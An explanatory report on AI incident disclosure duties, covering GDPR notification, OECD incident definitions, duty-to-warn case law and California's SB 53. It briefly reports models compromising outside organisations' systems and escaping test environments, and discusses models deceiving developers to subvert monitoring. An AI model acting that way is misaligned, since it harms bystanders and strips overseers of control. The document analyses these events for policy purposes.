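# When AI developers and deployers must disclose risks to public safety

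## What a disclosure duty is made of

A disclosure duty is an obligation to tell a named recipient about a risk or an event within a set time. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching its cybersecurity test records. By the next day it had found three cases in which a model had compromised an outside organisation's real computer systems. It then had to decide whom to tell and when.

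Disclosure duties exist largely because the party that knows about a danger is often not the party exposed to it, and may have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that were meant to be exercises. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

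### The six elements

A disclosure duty, in any industry, has to settle six things: who owes it, what kind of event or finding brings it into play (the trigger), how severe, likely or well established the harm must be (the threshold), how much the company must know, how long it then has (the reporting clock), and who receives the report. As a one-line rule:

> *Someone* must tell *a recipient* about *a trigger* that meets *the threshold* before *a reporting clock* runs out. The clock starts once they have *the required knowledge*.

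Personal data breaches supply a familiar example with no AI in it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the duty on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. With the terms of Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, filled in, the rule reads:

> *The controller* must tell *the data protection authority* about *a personal data breach* within *72 hours* of becoming *aware* of it, unless the breach is *unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk*.

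Under the GDPR, controllers must report a personal data breach unless it is unlikely to create a risk, so doubt counts in favour of reporting. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators, illustrates this threshold in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A hospital that loses access to critical medical data, even briefly, may have to cancel operations, which puts patients at risk. A media company that cannot send out its newsletters for a few hours is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

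Legislators can also set a numerical threshold, or do without one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both from outside AI. The criteria in EU rules for financial firms include whether a computer failure has affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for a large number of cases would defeat the purpose.

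The knowledge element, which is easier to overlook, sets how certain someone must be before they have to report. A rule can require a report on mere suspicion, on reasonable belief, or only once somebody has confirmed the cause. The GDPR requires controllers to notify once they are "aware" of a breach, which the EDPB interprets as having a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. If an employee loses a USB key full of unencrypted records, the controller counts as aware from the moment it realises the key is missing, even though it may never find out whether a stranger read the records. A possible network break-in is less clear-cut, so the controller may first investigate for a short period, and does not count as aware during that time. But if it fails to act promptly and a breach did occur, the authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

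Anthropic's dates show how a disclosure deadline can depend on what starts the clock. On 23 July, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, which amounts to suspicion. On 24 July, it identified the three incidents. A hypothetical 72-hour clock would have run out on Sunday 26 July if it had started at suspicion, and on 27 July if it had started at identification. If the rule had required a confirmed cause, the clock might not have started that week.

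Rules that demand a lot of knowledge up front have a further problem, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A company often cannot tell whether an event signals a wider danger until somebody has gathered more information, and the purpose of the report is to gather it. If an event fails to meet even one element of a duty, the duty does not apply. According to Mission Local, a California emergency-services official told a state hearing in August 2026 that the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's frontier AI law.

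A short deadline is easier to defend if the first report can be incomplete. A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must give reasons, but it may send its information in phases. The notice should eventually cover what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affected, the likely consequences and the controller's response. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and concentrating on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal was not yet law in late October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the member states had agreed their negotiating position and were waiting for the Parliament to settle its own.

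Who must be told can depend on how severe the risk is. The controller must tell the authority about a data breach that poses an ordinary risk. If the breach is likely to create a high risk, the controller must also tell the people whose data it concerns, so that they can protect themselves, and the authority can order it to do so.

### Developers and deployers

Deciding who owes the duty is harder for AI than for a lost USB key, because one organisation often makes the system and another uses it. A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", builds an AI model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service. When a law firm drafts documents with a commercial chatbot, the firm is the deployer and the company that built the chatbot is the developer. One company can be both, as Anthropic is when it uses its own models internally.

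Definitions of "deployer" vary slightly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a deployer as anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system in the event, which includes individual users and even attackers. That definition suits an archive meant to record every actor, but a disclosure duty needs the narrower sense because attackers can't be expected to report themselves.

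The split matters because the two parties see different things. Gomez and colleagues describe cases in which the developer can observe a dangerous event, such as a model helping somebody towards a biological weapon, but cannot see any harm that follows because it happens outside the developer's systems. If the threshold for disclosure is confirmed injury, the developer cannot tell whether it has been met. A deployer such as a hospital may be in the opposite position, able to see that a patient came to harm after a system's advice but unable to examine the model. Gomez and colleagues conclude more generally that a threshold will not work if it depends on data nobody holds, however carefully it is worded.

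Data protection law partly addresses the same difficulty. A "processor", meaning a firm that handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about any breach without undue delay. The processor does not have to assess the risk first; the controller does that. The EDPB treats the controller as aware of the breach once the processor has told it, and the 72 hours run from then.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

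A report can be about an incident, a near miss or a hazard. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition or capability that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. Examples include a flaw in a deployed system and a model's ability to escape a test environment.

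Not everyone draws the lines in the same places, and two widely used definitions part company over the near miss. One comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions often find their way into national law. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, wrote it up for the OECD after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

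- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to the same harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. They define a serious incident as one that involves death, serious harm to health or comparable damage in the other categories of harm, and they say smaller incidents can together count as a serious one.

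The other definition comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms. The database defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. It uses "issue" for a danger that has not yet produced an event or that nobody has yet detected. Unlike the OECD's definition of an incident, the database's does not require actual harm.

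Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count. The table shows how they treat four cases and which category each would probably fall into under the OECD's wording.

| Event | OECD wording | AI Incident Database |
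|---|---|---|
| A robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Hazard, if injury was plausible | Usually not near harm |
| A bank employee stops a transfer that a victim of a voice-cloning scam was about to make | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | Hazard only if one of the listed harms was plausible | Usually an issue or a product error |

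The word "alleged" marks another difference. The database's editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether each claim is true. To decide whether AI was involved, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An archive can be lenient on both points because a doubtful entry does little harm and an editor can correct it later, whereas a company that files a legal report, or fails to file one, may face an investigation or a fine.

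Even with an agreed definition, classifying events takes judgement. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models classify news stories under the 2024 wording. If the models label an event an incident but then classify two of its three articles as describing a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. Anthropic's case would also be hard to classify. Three organisations suffered real intrusions, and two of them had noticed nothing. Whether that counts as harm to property or a near miss depends on how one defines the harm of an intrusion.

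Researchers have not settled on one definition of "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the word for both harm events and near misses, but acknowledges that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) still listed the distinction between a realised incident and a near miss as an open problem. They also found that the EU, California and New York laws they examined define narrower reportable categories but not "incident" itself.

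The narrow sense of "incident" is more practical for disclosure duties. Much of the disagreement is over whether companies should have to report near misses and hazards at all, which is hard to state if a near miss is already defined as an incident. The broader definition also makes counts hard to compare, because a rise in "incidents" in the database may include events in which nobody was harmed.

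### Event reports, safety documents and dangerous users

People often use "disclosure" for three activities that have little in common beyond a company giving out information about risk.

Reporting an event is the activity that the six elements describe. Something happens, or somebody finds something, and a clock starts.

Developers publish routine safety documents on a schedule or when their own plans change. These documents explain how a developer intends to test its models, secure them and respond to danger. California's frontier AI law requires both routine documents and reports of specific events. According to the National Law Review, a developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, and must tell the state about a reportable event within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Publishing even an excellent framework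 does not remove the duty to report. Outsiders can judge an event against the framework, but they cannot learn from it that the event happened.

Reporting a dangerous user differs from reporting an event. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a plan to attack a former colleague. The system may work as its developer intended, refuse to help and cause no harm. The danger comes from the user, and a report would give the police a private individual's name and conversations, whereas an event report describes a product's behavior to a regulator.

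Reporting an incident to a regulator can overlap with reporting a person to the police. Perset and Aranda include intentional misuse in their definition of an incident, so a fraud committed with a cloned voice qualifies, and a developer could describe it to a regulator without identifying the fraudster. Whether the developer should also name that person to the police depends on privacy, on how well anyone can tell a real threat from talk, and on whether a company should be making that judgement. Setting a sensible threshold for reporting system failures does not resolve this separate dispute.

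## The legal and ethical grounds for a duty to disclose

Legislators can create a disclosure duty by statute. Where no statute applies, a company that knows about a danger may still have a duty to warn others under negligence law, which lets people sue over harm caused by another party's carelessness. Advocates of disclosure also argue on ethical grounds that the company knows things people at risk cannot find out, that its engineers have professional duties to the public, and that it exposes people to risks they never accepted. These legal and ethical grounds bind different people and have different limits, so a company can have a strong ethical duty to disclose but no legal one.

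### The duty to warn in negligence

Judge-made law in the United States imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. A passer-by who sees someone about to step into an open manhole is usually not liable for keeping quiet, even if shouting a warning would have been easy. The same is true of someone who learns that another person is planning violence. Courts make an exception when the person who keeps quiet has a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the potential victim.

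The best-known example is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The trial court had dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so the higher court took the allegations as true. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill an unnamed young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff, when she came home from Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational and released him on his promise to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

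The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if the therapist did not determine this but should have by the standards of the profession. Depending on the facts, reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, calling the police or taking some other step. Lawyers often call this a duty to warn, but a warning is only one way of fulfilling it.

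The psychologist's relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty to Tarasoff, even though she had never been his patient. Earlier courts had similarly held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. Knowing about a danger does not create the duty by itself. The campus police had held Poddar in custody, but the court found that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with either of them.

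The therapists' side raised two objections that AI companies now raise in similar form. The first was that nobody can predict violence reliably, and the American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' forecasts are wrong more often than right. The court replied that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession and is not liable merely because a judgement turns out badly. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved. The second objection was confidentiality. The court accepted that patients voice many threats and carry out few, so therapists should not routinely report them. A therapist may break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and must then do so discreetly.

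Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have held a therapist liable for failing to predict what colleagues would have predicted. His disagreement with the majority over the knowledge element would matter a great deal for a company that scans millions of conversations automatically. Under a "should have known" standard, the company might be liable over a conversation that its software flagged but no employee read.

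California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985, limiting therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Courts have also widened it. A California appeals court held in 2004 that a threat can count even if the therapist hears of it from someone other than the patient, and in 2018 the state's Supreme Court found a special relationship between universities and their students. The exception therefore reaches beyond medicine, but a court has to recognise each new relationship.

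### Dangers discovered after sale

A company can also owe a warning about its own product. The usual statement of this duty in the United States is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, writes the Restatements to summarise case law, and they bind nobody until a court adopts them. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001) adopted section 10 and reproduced it in full. A seller must warn after the sale if all four of these conditions hold:

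1. The seller is aware, or ought to be, that its product seriously endangers people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
3. The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

In 1982 John Lewis bought a second-hand snow blower that Ariens had made in 1966, and in 1988 he lost four fingers to it. Studies published in 1971 and 1975 had described accidents with snow blowers. The court adopted the rule but decided that Ariens owed Lewis no warning. A warning at the time of the studies would not have reached him, because he did not yet own the machine, and the company had no practical way of tracing later buyers. The duty also covers only substantial dangers, and a seller does not have to tell past customers that it has since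 designed something safer.

States differ on post-sale duties. The Massachusetts court noted that Iowa had adopted section 10, that New York, Kansas and North Dakota weighed similar factors, and that a federal appeals court expected Nebraska to impose no such duty.

The second and third conditions are often easier to meet for AI than for snow blowers. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has an account for each registered user and can message all of them in a day. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know who is running a copy, which puts it in a position closer to that of Ariens. Bystanders are even harder to warn. If a flaw in a model leads it to attack outside computer systems, the likely victims are not customers, and the developer may be unable to identify them until an attack has happened.

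The duty to warn is also harder to assign when a model is built into another company's product. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), a Minnesota case about a ventilator, the court held that the maker of its motor had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a potential fire hazard. By analogy, a developer might argue that it must warn only the deployers who build on its model, and that they must warn their own customers. That would be reasonable where the deployers pass the warning on.

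*Tarasoff* and section 10 both concern people at risk, and neither gives a regulator a right to be told anything. Both require reasonable care rather than setting a fixed reporting deadline, and a court normally applies them only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

### Rulings on AI companies

Judges have started to apply these doctrines to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of a suit that Megan Garcia had brought against Google and the chatbot company Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide. The companies argued that they had no special relationship with him. Garcia conceded that they had never had physical custody or control of him, and the judge was not persuaded that control over the app was an adequate substitute. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who is in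 a position to control that risk. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge found that Garcia had adequately alleged this kind of duty because the company had released the app to the public while allegedly aware of its dangers.

The judge also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. This strengthens the case for applying section 10 to AI, because the section covers only products and courts have disagreed about whether online platforms are products or services.

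The ruling is narrow. It came from a single trial court, under Florida law, before anyone had proved the allegations. It concerned the care owed to a user and did not decide whether a company must warn third parties. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), suggested that early wins of this kind may offer plaintiffs "false hope", but also that such suits might overwhelm the AI industry.

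Several suits against OpenAI directly raise the question of a duty to third parties. Families of those killed in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse the company of negligence for not alerting the police to the killer's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It had also argued that the courts of British Columbia should hear the cases, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). If OpenAI wins that argument, Californian judges may never decide how far *Tarasoff* applies to these cases. OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in Florida, where a woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman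 planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The facts alleged in a San Francisco case, Doe v. OpenAI, are closer to *Tarasoff*. An anonymous woman says that OpenAI's automated system flagged her ex-boyfriend's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons in August 2025 and shut it down. She says that an employee restored it the next day, although his chats named people he was stalking, and that the company warned none of them. Her claims include failure to warn, according to an account of the complaint on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In an emergency order in April 2026, a judge required OpenAI to keep the account locked for several weeks and to give her lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

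Another April 2026 ruling let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself. That decision was about whether a federal court should wait for related state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), so it also offers little guidance on duty.

*Tarasoff* gives OpenAI's argument some support. A therapist assesses one patient at a time, under professional standards that a court can apply, and no comparable standards yet exist for employees who review flagged chats. The police in that case had detained Poddar but still owed Tarasoff no duty. Against OpenAI's argument, people confide in chatbots, and the company holds the record of what they wrote and can end their access.

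Plaintiffs may not need to establish a special relationship, which matters only when the danger comes from someone else's conduct. The court in *Tarasoff* restated the ordinary rule that a defendant owes care to anyone its own conduct foreseeably endangers. This is presumably why the woman in the San Francisco case also alleges that ChatGPT's design reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and fixation. If a court accepts that a chatbot helped create a danger, the company looks less like a bystander and more like Ariens.

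### Unequal knowledge

Negligence law leaves large gaps, and the most common argument for filling them is that companies know far more about their systems than anyone else does. Arnold and Llerena use this argument to justify compulsory incident reporting. They argue that governments and the public have an interest in learning about dangerous events, that companies may be reluctant to volunteer them, and that AI is changing too quickly for outsiders to rely on settled practice. They add that the most capable models are often used only inside the companies developing them, so the gap in knowledge may widen.

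The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a developer can know more about an incident than the victim does. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI did not reveal until 21 July that the attack came from agents running on its own models, one of them unreleased, and that the agents had escaped from a test. Hugging Face could see the damage, but only OpenAI could explain that a safety evaluation had gone wrong, which others need to know to prevent a repeat.

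Unequal knowledge is a ground for disclosure by whoever holds the information, developer or deployer, and it covers hazards as well as incidents. It weakens once others know as much as the company does. Arnold and Llerena accept that some kinds of event will become less important to report as people understand them better. They also point out that information is only as valuable as the action it leads to, so a report to an agency with no power or expertise achieves little. Unequal knowledge also cannot justify telling everybody everything, because a public description of an unpatched security flaw would inform attackers too.

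### Professional codes

Engineers and computing professionals have duties of their own, whatever their employer decides. The *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, requires members to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If the organisation's leaders do nothing to reduce those risks, members may need to go outside the organisation. The ACM cautions that they should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can also do harm.

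The US National Society of Professional Engineers requires outside reporting, which the ACM leaves to the member's judgement. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify both the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The society's rule covers fewer situations, though, because it applies only when an engineer has formed a judgement and had it rejected.

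Both codes support a two-stage arrangement in which weak signs of danger are enough for an internal report but an outside report requires more. Their main limitation is that they bind individuals, not companies. Many people who build AI systems belong to neither society, and working on AI models generally requires no licence that a professional body could take away. An employee who follows either code may also lose their job for doing so, unless a whistleblower law applies.

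A code can still influence the law. The majority in *Tarasoff* quoted the American Medical Association's 1957 principles, which allowed a doctor to reveal a confidence if the law required it or if it became necessary to protect the welfare of an individual or the community. The principles permitted disclosure but did not themselves require it. The court used them to show that a warning would not have been unethical, and based the duty to warn on negligence law.

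### Risks that people did not accept

The remaining ground is the rights of the people exposed to risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Sven Ove Hansson (2003), a philosopher of risk, argued that everyone has a provisional moral right not to be exposed to risk by others. The right is provisional because an absolute one would forbid driving, which puts every pedestrian at some risk. Hansson argues that others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, pedestrians accept danger from cars and in return get ambulances, deliveries and the chance to drive.

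People who sign up for a chatbot accept some of its risks, at least those the company has described, but the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during testing had not accepted any. On this view, Anthropic owed them an explanation even if the intrusion was over, because they had a claim to know what its experiment had done to them. They could then check their systems, ask for compensation or object to further tests.

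A duty based on consent requires the party that imposes a risk to tell the people who bear it, so a confidential report to a regulator would not be enough. This ground does not apply where nobody can identify those people, or where the risk is so small and widespread that asking everyone would bring ordinary life to a halt. Disclosure alone also does not establish consent, because someone who learns about a danger but cannot avoid it has not agreed to it.

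### How likely must the harm be?

None of these grounds settles how probable a harm has to be before a company should speak up. One way to approach that is to compare what disclosure would prevent with what it would cost. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *r* the share of it that a warning would avert, and *C* the cost of disclosing, including the cost of false alarms. Disclosure is worthwhile on average when

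> *p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rH* gives the threshold, the probability above which the company should disclose:

> *p\** = *C* / (*rH*)

Suppose that a flaw in a medical system could injure 200 people, that a warning would prevent half of the injuries, and that the total burden of disclosing is equivalent to one injury. Then *p\** = 1 / (0.5 × 200) = 0.01, or 1%. To see why such a low figure can make sense, imagine 100 companies that each face this choice with exactly a 1% chance that the danger is real. If all of them disclose, their combined burden is equivalent to 100 injuries. On average, one of the dangers turns out to be real and the warning prevents 100 injuries, so the benefit equals the burden even though the other 99 warnings were about something that never happened.

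Larger harms lower the threshold, as the table shows with *r* and *C* unchanged.

| Injuries if the harm occurs (*H*) | Disclose above (*p\**) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% (never worthwhile) |
| 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 0.01% |

This is why a company should act on weaker evidence when more is at stake. A rumour too weak to justify a recall over minor injuries may justify a phone call about a possible mass poisoning. The other terms also affect the threshold. If a warning came so late that it prevented only 5% of the injuries in the example, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%.

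American judges have long reasoned this way. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The fourth condition in section 10, that the risk must justify the burden of a warning, is the same comparison without numbers.

The formula depends on *p*, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it for new AI behaviour. Reviewers who see a model evade its monitoring once might put the chance of serious harm anywhere between 0.01% and 5%, a range that spans the threshold in the medical example. Averaging their estimates gives a single number, but that requires deciding how much weight each guess deserves. The problem is worse for very large harms. For a million injuries the threshold is 0.0002%, and no one can tell a probability that small from zero, so almost any frightening scenario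 would meet it. The formula therefore needs a separate minimum standard of evidence alongside it.

The formula also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears them. The company pays much of *C*, in lost sales and legal fees, while other people suffer most of *H*. Suppose the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the injuries, through lawsuits. Its own break-even point in the medical example is 10%, so a company that considered only its own interests would keep quiet about every danger between 1% and 10%. This is a reason not to leave the calculation to the company. People who believe that those exposed to a danger have a right to be told would reject the formula's result in some cases. If a warning could not prevent any harm, *r* is zero and disclosure is never justified under the formula, but the people affected may still be entitled to know.

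Confidentiality is hard to include in *C*, because a promise to users is more than one cost among others. In the United States, confidentiality is also partly a legal requirement. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the Stored Communications Act generally bars service providers from giving customers' data to the government. The Act allows but does not require providers to disclose the contents of messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A 2% chance that a user will hurt many people next year could be well above the formula's threshold and still not count as an emergency under the Act.

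## What United States law requires

In the United States, state laws set the binding rules for reporting frontier AI incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test environment. White House officials have demanded such reports since October 2026, but they made the demand without naming a penalty for companies that refused.

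### Who must report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Trust but Verify*. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act before they understand a fast-moving technology, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state needs evidence in the meantime, including incident reports.

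The duty to report falls on every "frontier developer". As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A company can fall under the act before its model is finished if it has started a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

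A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have extra duties, and only they face the act's penalties.

Deployers have no duty to report under SB 53. The act does not cover a hospital that buys access to a frontier model. It probably does not cover a hospital that downloads and fine-tunes one either, because coverage depends on how much computing power the hospital itself used. Either hospital can still report harm that the developer may never hear about, because Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, also accepts reports from the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

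The act requires the developer to report any critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models, even if the incident happens outside California. It encourages but does not require reports about less powerful general models.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines as any of four things. The definition uses the term "weights", which are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output. Someone who copies them may be able to run the model.

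| Kind | What must have happened | Is actual harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with the weights | Someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm | Yes |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
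| Deception of the developer | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

A single injury makes an incident of the first or third kind reportable, but property damage alone does not. If a thief copied a company's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt or the stolen model caused a catastrophe.

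"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

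- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The legislature excluded information that a model gives out if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere. It also excluded lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

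These figures are high thresholds for purely financial harm. If a frontier model attacked banks without being instructed to and cost them $900 million without injuring anyone, the attack would not meet any of the three definitions that require harm. The same attack would count as a catastrophic harm if it cost the banks $1.1 billion.

The text is less clear about how much harm must occur for a catastrophic risk to have materialised. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain the outbreak after three deaths. The developer could argue that the risk was of more than 50 casualties and never materialised. A regulator could reply that three people died from the kind of danger the definition describes. The developer's reading fits the wording more closely, but a cautious company would report the incident.

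A model's deception of its developer is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone comes to harm. Deceiving someone else, such as a hospital that uses the model, would not be enough. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, though a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking skills, apparently still counts. And it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the act defines using the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The act does not define how large an increase is material, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own model's deception qualifies.

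Some accounts of SB 53 misquote the definition, possibly because the act contains two versions. The second version, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, is part of the act's protections for employees who raise concerns and does not apply to the duty to report incidents. It covers foundation models generally, and it adds property damage or loss to the harms that can result from interference with the model weights.

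### Deadlines and what a report contains

Under section 22757.13, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. The act does not define discovery, which is harder to determine than awareness of a data breach because three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has occurred. A developer that knows it has lost control of a model, but not that anyone was injured, can argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

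If the developer learns that such an incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline drops to 24 hours. The developer must then report to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES. The act does not make clear whether the developer must also send Cal OES the ordinary report, so sending both reports is safer.

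The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to injure somebody for the first time, there is no critical safety incident yet and the rule does not apply, unless the model has also deceived the developer in the way the act describes.

A report has to contain four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
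- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include the cause, the number of people affected or what the developer has done in response, although a description could include them. The GDPR eventually requires more than this for a data breach. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

Developers file reports through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

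As of early December 2026, neither Cal OES nor any developer had publicly confirmed any incident report filed under SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's position is that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met it. The research organisation GovAI found in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public had instead learned of recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, and announcements by AI companies and by the companies that their agents had breached.

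Cal OES may have received reports that the public doesn't know about, because the reports are confidential. Starting 1 January 2027, it must give the legislature and governor a yearly, anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. That summary may be the first official indication of whether it has received any reports.

### Risks from internal use

Developers may use a model inside the company for months before they release it, and an incident during that period can still qualify under SB 53.

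Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, unless they notify Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. A developer that made no assessments would risk violating the act, because its published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the act requires it to follow that framework.

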